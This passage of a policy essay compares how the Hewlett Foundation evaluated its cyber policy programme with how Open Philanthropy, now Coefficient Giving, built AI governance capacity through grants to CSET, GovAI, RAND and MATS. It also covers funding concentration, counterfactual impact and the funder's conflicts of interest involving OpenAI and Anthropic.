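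Hewlett might have done some of this without the evaluation, since Camber noted that the foundation already knew about the political imbalance and was working on it. Hewlett also rejected or ignored some ideas, such as interviewees' suggestion of a reserve fund for when an unexpected event, like the FBI's dispute with Apple over a locked iPhone, makes politicians receptive. Larger unrestricted grants served some of the same purpose, and grantees later told Informing Change that these grants had let them move quickly.

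Hewlett also kept funding universities. *Building the cyber policy talent pipeline*, which the foundation wrote while the programme was still running, reports nearly 60 grants to more than 20 universities. But the anchor grants' share of the total fell sharply, because Hewlett had awarded $67 million by the end of 2017 and awarded about $90 million more after that. The programme's final cost of $163.6 million was about $30 million above the total Hewlett had announced at the renewal. The late grants to four minority-serving colleges may account for much of the difference.

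Camber also surveyed grantees in 2017 and 2018, and it and the foundation presented the survey to grantees at a meeting, according to an agenda from the Hewlett Foundation (2018). The foundation sought criticism early, heard some that was unwelcome and moved money in response, which is close to what Brest meant by strategic philanthropy. It could move money because it had kept some uncommitted. The anchor grants drew the most criticism but were the hardest to change.

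### The final evaluation

In the summer of 2022, Hewlett commissioned the consultancy Informing Change to evaluate the whole programme, which had about 18 months left. The consultants read internal memos, studies of the field and earlier evaluations, and used survey data that Camber had collected. They also interviewed Hewlett's staff, a sample of grantees, consultants who had supported the programme, and other funders.

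They were most positive about universities. Enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, and other universities had started their own. Interviewees agreed that Hewlett deserved at least some of the credit. But demand for graduates with expertise in cyber policy was still low. If it stays low, universities will train people the field can't hire.

Think tanks had used Hewlett's money to start or expand cyber teams. Some of their researchers went on to government jobs, and others testified before Congress. But Informing Change could not fully establish how much the think tanks had influenced policy, since much of the advice is given informally or in confidence. Camber's former officials had likewise preferred telephone calls.

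Work on journalism and public explanation received a small share of the budget and some of the warmest praise. Interviewees said that reporters understood the subject better and covered it in more depth, but disagreed about whether this had improved understanding among policymakers and the public. One grantee thought there were still far too few knowledgeable reporters. Hewlett also had some independent evidence from scholars at George Washington University, whom it had paid to analyse news coverage. Their first study, of major outlets from 2014 to 2017, found that cyber stories had become more common but that many covered the latest breach rather than policy, according to the Hewlett Foundation. The last study in the series covers news up to March 2023.

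The evaluators heard mixed opinions on diversity. Hewlett had considered gender, geography and political outlook from early on, and added race after it launched a racial justice initiative in 2020. The four minority-serving colleges, Florida A&M University, Florida International University, Spelman College and Turtle Mountain Community College, had the least time to build anything before Hewlett left.

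Grantees also reported that technologists and policy experts remained divided, despite progress in bringing them together. That division was one of the main reasons Hewlett had entered the field. Informing Change nevertheless judged the field stronger and better connected than in 2014, and agreed with most grantees that Hewlett had made a significant difference.

### Evidence the evaluators lacked

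Hewlett paid for the evaluation, and under its guide the staff of the programme under review choose the evaluators, manage them, and read their reports before release to check for sensitive information and the accuracy of passages about advocacy. Hewlett also tells evaluators that it doesn't want flattery, and it published Camber's report with the harsh comments left in, so its funding does not seem to have suppressed criticism.

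The choice of interviewees is a greater concern. Grantees are grateful to their funders and may want more money from them, and consultants who worked on a programme have a stake in its reputation. Informing Change quoted some outside experts, but the harshest critics Camber heard from were former officials. If the final evaluation had asked officials the same questions seven years later, it would have shown whether their views had changed.

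The evaluation also had no comparison group, although Hewlett's principles call for some point of comparison in every evaluation. A 2017 review of the foundation's evaluations had already found a shortage of such comparisons. An invented example shows why they matter. Enrolment rises from 100 to 200 students at the universities Hewlett funded, and from 100 to 170 at similar universities without its money. A simple comparison would credit Hewlett with 30 of the 100 extra students. But if the other universities were copying Hewlett's grantees, the foundation would also deserve credit for some of their 70. Informing Change found that other universities had started programmes, which could mean either that Hewlett's influence spread or that the field would have grown without it.

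In 2016 Camber had suggested comparing Harvard's two cyber programmes, a small and fairly cheap one at the Berkman Center and a far better-funded one at the Kennedy School, which had $15 million from the Belfers. Following both for several years could have shown what the extra money bought. Camber's map could also have served as a baseline if somebody had redrawn it in 2023 and counted the new links between experts and officials.

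The smaller studies that Hewlett commissioned as it left the field were no more independent. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Covering Cyber*, researchers examined 17 cybersecurity degree programmes, all at Hewlett grantees. The researchers worked at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also a grantee, and the Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2023) records a $52,000 grant for the study. The journalist Garrett Graff, who wrote a history of the field for Hewlett, was director of cyber initiatives at Aspen Digital, which organises an annual media event with the foundation. These people know the subject well, but their ties to Hewlett leave them badly placed to ask whether its money should have gone elsewhere.

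Informing Change published its summary in October 2023, before the programme closed, so it could report only what people expected to happen after Hewlett left.

### Durability after 2023

Most of those expectations are about what would survive. Many interviewees were confident that the university centres and degree programmes would last, which is plausible because universities can support them with tuition fees and other income. Informing Change was unsure whether the think tanks and other non-academic groups had the money to continue. The Hewlett Foundation was more optimistic, predicting in its closing statement that the field would "persist and thrive".

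Hewlett's departure has tested the field less severely than the closing date suggests. Because Hewlett often made multi-year grants, money awarded in 2023 could still have been paying salaries in 2025. The foundation also continued to host Verify, its media event with Aspen Digital. About 90 journalists, officials, researchers and technology executives attended in spring 2024, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Navigating the future* (2024). In February 2026, after little more than two years without a programme in the field, the foundation announced new grants for work on technology and security.

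Counting the institutions that still exist would also be a poor test, because the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for example, is older than the Hewlett Foundation and was never likely to close. A fair test would compare the number of people each grantee employed on cyber policy in 2023 with the number five years later, and check who was paying them.

The programme did worst on the test of how varied the field's funders were, and there was little variety throughout. Camber reported in 2016 that grantees had found little new money and that some were taking funds from their other programmes to keep cyber work going. Seven years later, Informing Change still described Hewlett as one of few funders in the field.

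The evidence on people is more encouraging. Researchers moved from Hewlett's think tanks into government, and fellowships gave technologists a way in. One fellowship, TechCongress, places technologists in congressional offices and had more than 200 applicants, according to the Open Technology Institute's *Year In Review* (2017). The institute belongs to New America, one of the think tanks Camber rated most highly. The number of applicants suggests that many technologists wanted to work on policy, whoever paid for the training. But weak demand for graduates and the difficulty of getting tenure make it harder to stay in the field.

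### Whether Hewlett kept other funders away

Some of Informing Change's interviewees blamed the shortage of funders on Hewlett's large early grants, and the order of events partly supports them. In March 2014 staff told the board that Hewlett could not build the field alone, certainly not on $4 million a year. They planned to use early grants to show other foundations that they could make a difference, and had begun talking to some about working together. Eight months later Hewlett committed another $45 million on its own. Inside Philanthropy, in *Hewlett's Is Upping Its Bet on Cybersecurity*, called Hewlett "far and away the largest" philanthropic funder of cybersecurity.

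But foundations were avoiding cybersecurity before Hewlett arrived. Inside Philanthropy also noted that many large funders had cut back their national security work after the Cold War and that few had returned. Hewlett's size can't explain either fact. Informing Change itself thought it had made sense for Hewlett to go first, because few foundations take such risks.

The two explanations may both be right, because the headline figure was misleading. Apart from the anchor grants, the programme still had only $4 million a year, the same budget that staff had called too small for the job. Outsiders saw a field with a wealthy funder, while many of its groups were short of money. Hewlett could have corrected that impression with little effort by publishing what each part of the field still lacked. The best evidence on the two explanations would come from foundations that considered funding cybersecurity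 in 2015 and decided against it.

### From cyber policy to AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Hewlett's cyber programme closed 13 months later, on a date Hewlett had chosen in 2017. Setting the date early gave grantees six years to prepare and let the foundation free the money for something else. The cyber programme had begun with money from a five-year nuclear security programme that ended in 2014. But the date also meant that Hewlett stopped building expertise on technology policy just as politicians began asking urgently for advice about AI. Camber had warned in 2016 that chances to influence policy often come without notice and don't last long.

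Some of the people and institutions Hewlett had funded went on to work on AI. Informing Change found that Hewlett-funded cyber think tanks had hired researchers who study AI and machine learning. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity have adapted the US government's voluntary AI risk management framework for general-purpose models. Mayer, whose fellowship Hewlett had funded, became the Justice Department's first chief AI officer in February 2024.

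These cases suggest that cyber expertise transfers fairly well to AI policy. Both fields involve software that companies build, governments want to use and few officials understand. Hewlett's contribution is harder to judge. Berkeley and Stanford had strong AI researchers long before 2014, and Open Philanthropy, not Hewlett, provided the money to start Georgetown's centre. Mayer was already a gifted computer scientist when Hewlett found him. Hewlett's money probably mattered most to the think tank teams, because its grants had started some of them and their finances looked least secure when it left.

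Hewlett has since returned with an argument much like the one it made about cybersecurity in 2014. RealClearPolicy's *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight* (2026) argued in April that government moves slowly, industry moves fast, and neither can close the gap alone. Amber Miller, the foundation's president, repeated the point in July when she announced the new programme on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. One early grant to Stanford's Hoover Institution supports a Tech Futures Lab and a yearly meeting of officials, technology executives and academics, led by the political scientist Amy Zegart and the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster. If the meeting is small and aims at practical proposals, it will resemble the kind Camber recommended.

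Hewlett has been more cautious with AI than it was with cybersecurity. It announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February 2026 and planned another $10 million for the rest of the year, whereas it made the anchor grants in cybersecurity within eight months of starting that programme. Its AI budget of about $20 million a year is larger than the cyber programme's average of $16 million, but other foundations are less likely to see that budget as a reason to stay out, because Coefficient Giving already spends far more in the field. Hewlett was almost alone in funding cybersecurity.

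## What Open Philanthropy's money built in AI governance

Hewlett paid two consultancies to judge its cyber programme and published their criticisms. Open Philanthropy has mostly explained its AI governance grants in its own essays, and its grantees describe their results in annual reports, which they write partly to attract donors. Berger admitted in the 2025 letter from Coefficient Giving that he had struggled for years to describe the organisation's track record. While preparing to rename the organisation, his staff wrote a short summary of its biggest wins, which leaves out the failures, as Karnofsky's historical cases do.

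Open Philanthropy paid for criticism of its views on AI risk. It held a contest for essays that would influence those views, and Berger and Oehlsen write that it gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged them. But the paper was about AI risk, so it can't show whether the grants worked.

Grantees publish some information that is fairly easy to check, such as who works for them, who funds them and where their former staff went. That is enough to apply the four tests of durable capacity, at least roughly.

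### Georgetown's centre

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is the most useful case because both funders supported it. Open Philanthropy started it with $55 million in January 2019. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a two-year, $2 million grant that November for CyberAI, a CSET team that studies AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* announced the center before it had published anything, so "largest" can only have referred to its budget.

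In a report on its first three years, CSET said its two main goals were to produce research that influences policy and to prepare its own researchers for careers in policymaking. It collected and translated original documents on a large scale and used them to answer questions that officials were asking. By the end of 2021 it had published 165 reports, translated 357 documents from China and Russia, and spent more than 40,000 hours preparing data.

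Melissa Flagg, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence who became a senior fellow at CSET, said that she had access to more data at CSET than in the Pentagon. She was praising CSET, a former employer, in its own brochure, but her claim is plausible. A large database takes years to build, and few funders would pay for one through small project grants. CSET's director thanked its supporters for freeing researchers from the constraints of short-term contracts, the benefit that both Karnofsky and Brest expected from flexible money.

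CSET grew from two employees in December 2018 to 53 full-time staff three years later. Its founder, Jason Matheny, left for a White House post in February 2021, about two years into Open Philanthropy's five-year grant. Open Philanthropy had relied on his record when it made the grant, but it did not withdraw. CSET announced Dewey Murdick as its new director in July, and in August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years as general support. By then Open Philanthropy was backing an institution with a record of its own, as Hewlett would have. Helen Toner, who had helped found CSET, took over in September 2025.

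### Staff who went into government

Because of its second goal, CSET counts some departures as successes. By the end of 2021 it had employed 95 staff and 78 students, and 19 of these people had moved into public service, which is a lot for a three-year-old organisation. About 42 staff had left by then, so even if all 19 were staff, fewer than half of the departing staff had gone into government.

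Some of them reached senior posts. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, became senior director for technology and national security, according to *Tarun Chhabra*, a profile from Indiaspora, a network for people of Indian origin. Saif Khan, a research fellow who wrote about semiconductors, went to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. He served there as a director for technology and national security, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland.

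It is less clear how much CSET did for each of them. Chhabra had already worked for the National Security Council and as a speechwriter at the Pentagon. Cindy Martinez came to CSET from the Department of Homeland Security and went on to the Defense Department's AI centre. CSET was useful to people like them as a place to learn about AI between government jobs, but the total overstates how many new people it brought into the field. Khan is a better example of a newcomer CSET helped. He was a technology lawyer when he joined in 2019, and by the end of 2021 he was advising the White House on the subject he had studied.

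Students' careers are harder to track. Tina Huang joined CSET as an analyst while studying for a master's degree, spent time in a congressional office through a CSET fellowship, and then managed a policy programme at Stanford. Another former student became a data scientist at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. CSET chose these stories for a brochure, so they don't show what its students usually go on to do.

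### Tracing a policy back to CSET

CSET makes its largest claims in policy on semiconductors, the chips that power AI systems. It says that surprisingly little research existed in 2019 on what chips meant for national security. In more than ten studies, CSET argued that China still depended on the United States and its allies for the machines that make advanced chips, so controls on exporting those machines would work only if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan joined in. It also recommended public incentives to make more chips in the United States.

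Several links between this research and policy are on the public record. In June 2021, a White House report on supply chains cited CSET's work on the semiconductor workforce. Khan testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before he joined the National Security Council. At the request of Congress, CSET also made recommendations for the CHIPS for America Act, which became law as part of the 2021 defence authorisation act.

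CSET's descriptions of its influence on Congress vary. In its three-year report, it claims in one place that it made recommendations for the act and in another that its findings were "incorporated into" it. In its next major review, CSET (2023) claimed only to have laid "part of the groundwork" for the larger CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. This more cautious claim is easier to believe, because Congress had other reasons to act, including a chip shortage and rivalry with China, and chip companies stood to receive much of the money. A citation shows that an official found a study useful, but the official may have used it to support a decision already made.

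The same problem affects CSET's claim about investment in China. In February 2023 two of its researchers identified more than 160 American entities that had invested in Chinese AI companies. President Biden later issued an executive order on such investments, which CSET says reflected some of its report's recommendations. But CSET also notes that it published the report at the height of the debate, so officials were already considering restrictions.

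A smaller case is more convincing, because a correction is easier to trace than a contribution to a law. In 2019 people in Washington were repeating an estimate that China spent $70 billion a year on AI research and development. CSET concluded that the figure was probably about ten times too high, and the White House later cited its analysis. Anyone can compare the figure officials were using with the one that replaced it. Mark Lewis, a former director of defence research and engineering, recalled that colleagues at the Pentagon often cited CSET's work on Chinese AI and that no other source offered comparable insight. His praise also appears in CSET's own report, but former officials with similar backgrounds told Camber that most academic work on cyber policy was useless.

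Even perfect evidence of CSET's influence would not settle whether the grant was valuable. Open Philanthropy entered AI governance to reduce the risk of catastrophe, while CSET's most visible influence has been on competition with China. Muehlhauser accepted this kind of mismatch in 2020, writing that Open Philanthropy would fund work on immediate issues if it had a decent chance of improving long-run outcomes, whether or not the grantee shared its concerns. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states. On that view, good advice about chip controls is a success. Someone who thinks the main danger is a race between the United States and China might consider the same advice harmful, so CSET's work is subject to the sign uncertainty Muehlhauser described.

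### Who pays for CSET

When it received the second large grant, CSET called Open Philanthropy its main funder and put its total funding at more than $100 million. CSET's 2023 donor list, which groups donors into brackets by amount, shows more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy. The next bracket, from $1 million to $6 million, contains only the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and Hewlett, and nine other donors gave less than $1 million each. If all the other donors had given the most their brackets allow, they would have given about $22 million together, and Open Philanthropy's share would still be 82%. If they had all given the least, its share would be more than 95%.

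Murdick promised in the 2023 report to diversify CSET's funding. The *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists several new donors, including Microsoft, Google Research, the National Science Foundation and an AI safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. None of the new donors had given as much as $500,000.

CSET's *2025 Annual Report* lists only gifts made that year, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on the list. They may simply have made no new gift in 2025, because CSET had expected the 2021 grant to sustain it through that year. The investor Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave at least $1 million, and Hewlett gave between $100,000 and $999,999.

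If so, 2026 is the first year in which CSET has had to replace most of its income. More than $100 million over the seven years from 2019 to 2025 averages at least $14 million a year. Donors in the lower brackets gave at most about $4.4 million in 2025, so Falls and Google.org would have had to give roughly $10 million between them to bring the total up to that average. They may have done so, since the top bracket has no upper limit, but the list shows only that they gave at least $2 million.

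The centre reported 63 full-time staff in 2023. CSET's *Our Team* now lists 56 people, but seven are non-resident fellows or affiliates, which leaves about 49, or a fifth fewer than in 2023. The reasons may include tighter money, unfilled posts, and staff moving into government, as CSET intends.

Hewlett's first grant for CyberAI ended in 2021, and its cyber programme closed two years later. CyberAI was still publishing in 2025 and had plans for 2026. Its survival is weak evidence that the work Hewlett funded at other think tanks will last, because CyberAI was part of CSET, which Open Philanthropy was paying for. Informing Change doubted that Hewlett's think tanks had the money to continue, and CSET was better protected than most of them. Hewlett also hasn't entirely stopped funding CSET. According to the Hewlett Foundation, it gave the centre another $275,000 for general support in October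 2024.

CSET therefore has a more varied set of funders than it did in 2021, but it also takes money from Google.org, Apple and Nvidia, whose industry it studies. A centre with one patron can lose all its funding if that patron withdraws, while one with many corporate donors might find it harder to recommend rules those donors dislike.

CSET does best on the fourth test, the ability to take up new questions. It began work on AI and cybersecurity in 2020 and on biotechnology in 2021. In May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT's release, its researchers published a test of whether GPT-3, an early language model, could write disinformation. It also started Foretell, a forecasting platform where nearly 2,000 people made predictions about technology and security, and then prepared to hand it over to another organisation. In 2025 its teams wrote about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and about Chinese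 hackers who had used Anthropic's tools. Unrestricted money probably helped, because researchers didn't have to ask permission to change subject.

### GovAI and RAND

While CSET was meant to advise officials, Open Philanthropy supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for an earlier stage of the work. In 2020 Muehlhauser gave GovAI as his example of research into how AI might develop and which goals would be worth pursuing, and of a place that finds and trains capable people. He needed this research to reduce his own sign uncertainty, so GovAI's work was partly meant to help Open Philanthropy decide what else to fund.

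Open Philanthropy continued to fund GovAI with two grants totaling $2,995,207 in February 2025, following others in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, an unofficial copy of the funder's grant description. Frequent grants from the same funder leave GovAI exposed if that funder changes its mind.

Muehlhauser gave reasons for funding GovAI but reported no results. GovAI's effects are also harder to see than CSET's, because research that persuades a funder to drop a bad idea doesn't lead to a law or hearing. GovAI's research may have helped Open Philanthropy become more specific about AI policy by 2025, but so did many other things, including seeing what the new AI systems could do. Open Philanthropy could clear this up by publishing which studies changed its mind about which grants. It could also count the people GovAI trained and record where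 they were working five years later.

RAND is a large research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s. It existed for decades before anyone funded AI governance, so its survival would be little evidence of Open Philanthropy's effect. Better tests are whether RAND's work on AI would continue without the funder's money and how independent that work is.

There is one useful piece of evidence on grantees' independence. RAND researchers found that the language models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Another group that Open Philanthropy had funded found that models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The two studies tested somewhat different conditions, so both could be right. RAND's finding was less alarming than Open Philanthropy's own view of the danger, and Berger and Oehlsen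 cited it as a reason to support people who disagree.

RAND's result also went out of date quickly. In February 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their models were approaching the point at which they could help someone design a biological weapon. A finding that current models are safe can be outdated within a year or two, so the lasting value is in a team that can repeat the test. A single project grant may pay for the first test without paying to keep that team together.

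Open Philanthropy also paid established institutions to teach officials about AI. For example, it supported the Wilson Center in Washington, which ran seminars for congressional staff and some members of Congress. Such grants are cheap because the institution already has a building, a reputation and an audience. They do less to meet the first test, because an established institution can easily drop a new subject.

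Berger and Oehlsen list policy work that they value, but make clear that Open Philanthropy funded only some of it. The list includes "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises certain safeguards if its model shows a dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment, a Hewlett grantee, helped develop these commitments, as did several AI companies and the British government.

### A small bet on training

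Open Philanthropy's best example of a long shot is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what was then a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff and runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each.

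That first grant was less than 0.5% the size of CSET's. MATS fits Karnofsky's description of a hit better than CSET does. CSET began with a large budget and a director who had run an intelligence research agency, and it did more or less what its founders had planned. Berger recalls that MATS, like many of the grantees he now considers most important, did not look important at the start.

According to MATS, more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger believes these alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. He discloses in the same letter that his wife works for MATS. Most of the training is technical, so it affects governance mainly through alumni who join government bodies or advise them.

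The 80% figure doesn't show how many of these people entered the field because of MATS. The programme accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people who can get through such a selection are likely to do well anyway. MATS could estimate its effect by following the applicants it only just rejected, who should be similar to the ones it only just accepted. To take an invented example, if 80 out of 100 scholars and 55 out of 100 near misses found jobs in AI safety, the programme's effect would be nearer 25 people than 80.

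Keeping people in independent institutions is a separate problem. Berger writes that some of the people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Coefficient Giving does not intend to match that pay, though it is considering raising its salaries and expects to help other organisations raise theirs. A researcher who joins a company stays in the field but can no longer criticise that company as an outsider.

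### Funding in 2025 and 2026

By rough outside estimates made in mid-2026, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and would give about $1 billion in 2026. Governance is only part of these totals. The technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, about two-fifths of that year's estimated total, and the rest includes training and other work as well as policy.

The next largest source is Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on their giving. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is new to this kind of grantmaking. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit. The Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences.

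| Funder of AI safety work | Estimate for 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
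| Three smaller funders | $6 million | $30 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1,780 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 74% | 56% |

The figures for 2026 are especially uncertain. Longview's depends on the second half of the year matching the first, and Macroscopic's comes from a job advertisement. Some money is counted twice because a few of these funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is also hard to reconcile with Berger's March letter, in which he warned that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because some staff would focus on creating new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028.

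If the estimates are roughly right, the field is becoming less dependent on one funder even while that funder gives more. A standard way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the sum, which gives the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated. For the several organisations funding the field, that number is about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026.

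### Depending on a funder that has not left

Coefficient Giving has set no date for leaving AI and plans to grow, so nobody knows which of its grantees could manage without its funding. CSET comes closest to a test, but it is an unusually easy case because it belongs to a rich university, works on a subject that both American parties care about, and had seven years to look for other donors.

If Coefficient Giving had halved its giving in 2025, the field would have lost $200 million, more than all the other funders in the table gave together. To replace it, they would have had to give almost two and a half times as much as they did. On the 2026 figures, the field would lose $500 million, and the others would have to give about 64% more. That is a much smaller percentage increase, but few foundations could raise their budgets by that much in a year.

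The new funders may also be less independent of one another than they look. Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of an AI company, and other new donors are likely to have made their money in the same industry. If so, a collapse in the value of AI companies would reduce several funders' budgets at once. Hewlett had to cut its grants by 40% after the 2008 crash, even though its fortune did not depend on the subject it was funding.

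Decisions about grants are even more concentrated than the total for 2026 suggests. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI grants, roughly two-thirds of the staff at all the funders in the table. Longview has 13, and no other funder has more than eight. A new donor without staff is likely to ask one of the large funders for advice. If that donor gives through Coefficient Giving, the same programme officers choose the grantees. A think tank whose five donors all follow one adviser could lose them all at once.

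Fast growth makes it harder for a funder to leave later. An institute that doubles its staff on a generous grant must later find twice as much money elsewhere, and CSET's experience suggests that other donors come slowly and give much less. A funder could reduce this risk by paying a smaller share of each grantee's budget as the grantee grows. But a fixed cap would hurt groups working on unpopular questions, because they have the fewest other sources of money, and Open Philanthropy entered the field to support those groups.

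### How much would have happened anyway

AI governance has grown a great deal since the release of ChatGPT. Berger and Oehlsen describe several changes that no foundation could have caused. Investment in AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 figure. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, made AI a priority. The heads of leading AI companies called for action on catastrophic risk, and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began working on AI safety. Many people would have started working on AI policy in 2023 even if Open Philanthropy had never existed.

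CSET added 61 full-time staff between December 2018 and 2023, 51 of them by the end of 2021. ChatGPT can't explain that early growth because it did not exist yet. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding at that point. Hewlett might have financed a smaller centre, but its first grant to CSET was $2 million, and it had already committed most of its early cyber funding to three universities.

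ChatGPT then increased the demand for what CSET had built. Congress had invited CSET's experts to testify about a dozen times in the center's first three years, and they testified eight times in 2023 alone. Its newsletter passed 11,000 subscribers that year, which CSET attributed to the surge of interest in AI. The two causes worked together, since hearings need both politicians who want advice and experts ready to give it. Without CSET, the senators would still have held hearings, but would probably have relied more on companies and on people who had studied the subject for only a few months.

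This also affects what "would have happened anyway" means. Suppose, in another invented example, that a funder's early grants raise the number of people in a field from 200 to 400 by 2022. Public interest then brings in 1,600 more by 2026, with or without the grants. The funder is responsible for half of the field in 2022 but only a tenth in 2026. Which figure matters depends on when governments make important decisions. People who entered the field because of ChatGPT arrived too late to influence the CHIPS laws of 2021 and 2022. For the laws Congress is debating now, a researcher who arrived in 2023 may be just as useful as one who arrived in 2019.

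The estimate of one-tenth could be too low, because early recruits may have trained or hired later ones. It could also be too high if some of the 200 people the funder supported would soon have found other funding. Some of Hewlett's grantees suspected that its large early grants had kept other foundations away, and the $55 million that CSET began with may have had the same effect. Few other donors offered CSET large sums in its first five years, but its donor lists don't show whether they thought the subject unimportant or the centre already well funded.

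Open Philanthropy paid for training and new institutions for ten years, but its own Berger and Oehlsen still saw a severe shortage of both. They contrasted AI safety with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers. Demand for trained people has probably grown faster than any foundation could train them. A survey that asked people in AI governance when they entered the field and who paid for their first job in it would separate Open Philanthropy's contribution from ChatGPT's better than any total can.

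## Keeping the field independent of its funders

An institute can survive, grow and hire good researchers while avoiding every conclusion that would displease the people it depends on, whether they are its donors, the companies it studies or the officials it advises.

| Source of capture | How it would show | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's views | Grantees rarely contradict the donor, and researchers who do so struggle to get money | Several independent funders, outside reviewers, support for critics |
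| The industry under study | Research favours rules that companies already accept | Limits on company money, published ties, recusal (stepping aside from a decision) |
| The government the field advises | Researchers avoid criticising agencies they hope to advise or join | Unrestricted private money, contacts in both parties, support for outside critics |

A donor can shape a field's opinions without pressuring anyone. In a hypothetical example, 100 researchers apply to one funder, and they split evenly over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The funder supports 30 of the 50 who think it could and 10 of the 50 who disagree. Nobody changes their mind, yet 75% of the funded researchers think a catastrophe is possible, and a senator who consults them will get the false impression that the field largely agrees. A promise not to interfere with grantees' work protects them from pressure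 but doesn't prevent this kind of selection.

### Karnofsky's precautions

Karnofsky openly accepted some risk of this kind when he let friends advise him and seek grants. To limit it, staff disclosed their ties, looked for counterarguments and consulted colleagues who had no such ties. They were also supposed to understand the most important issues themselves, as far as practical, and to ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgement.

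All five take place inside the organisation and depend on the staff whose judgement is in doubt. A colleague who has never met the applicant may still share the applicant's outlook, because Open Philanthropy hired many people from the same community.

At first, outsiders could also check staff members' relationships with grantees, because Open Philanthropy published them in its grant descriptions. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organisation generally stopped doing so in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

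The private rules became stricter. By 2025, Open Philanthropy required everyone who investigated grants to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might cause a conflict. Its lawyers reviewed the lists and decided what each person had to do, which could mean telling the approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or withdrawing. Staff also could not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. This improves on Karnofsky's precautions because someone other than the investigator decides how serious a conflict is. But outsiders can't tell how often the lawyers made anyone step aside. Coefficient Giving could publish a yearly count without naming anybody.

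### A seat on OpenAI's board

One of the few disclosures Open Philanthropy left online concerns a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support over three years, far more than it had given any other group working on AI risk. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance.

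OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for safety research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

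According to the disclosure, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemates, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading organisations of its kind largely on the views of its technical advisers, but it didn't say whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisers it relied on. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the announcement before publication.

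Critics still quote that disclosure. It let outsiders judge the grant for themselves, which private lists can't do, but it did not remove the conflict.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. Karnofsky held the board seat for a few years, but his influence is hard to establish because nobody knows what the rest of the board would have done without him. The grant may have made OpenAI more careful, or it may have done harm by giving the company a reputation for safety that helped it recruit and grow. Karnofsky has since acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world overall.

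### Ties to Anthropic

The Amodeis left OpenAI and, with five others, founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025). He later led the development of a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions Anthropic will take as its models become more capable.

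Open Philanthropy's main donor bought part of a leading AI company, and Open Philanthropy's former head went to work there. When Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, raised the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger firmly denied it and said his organisation lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

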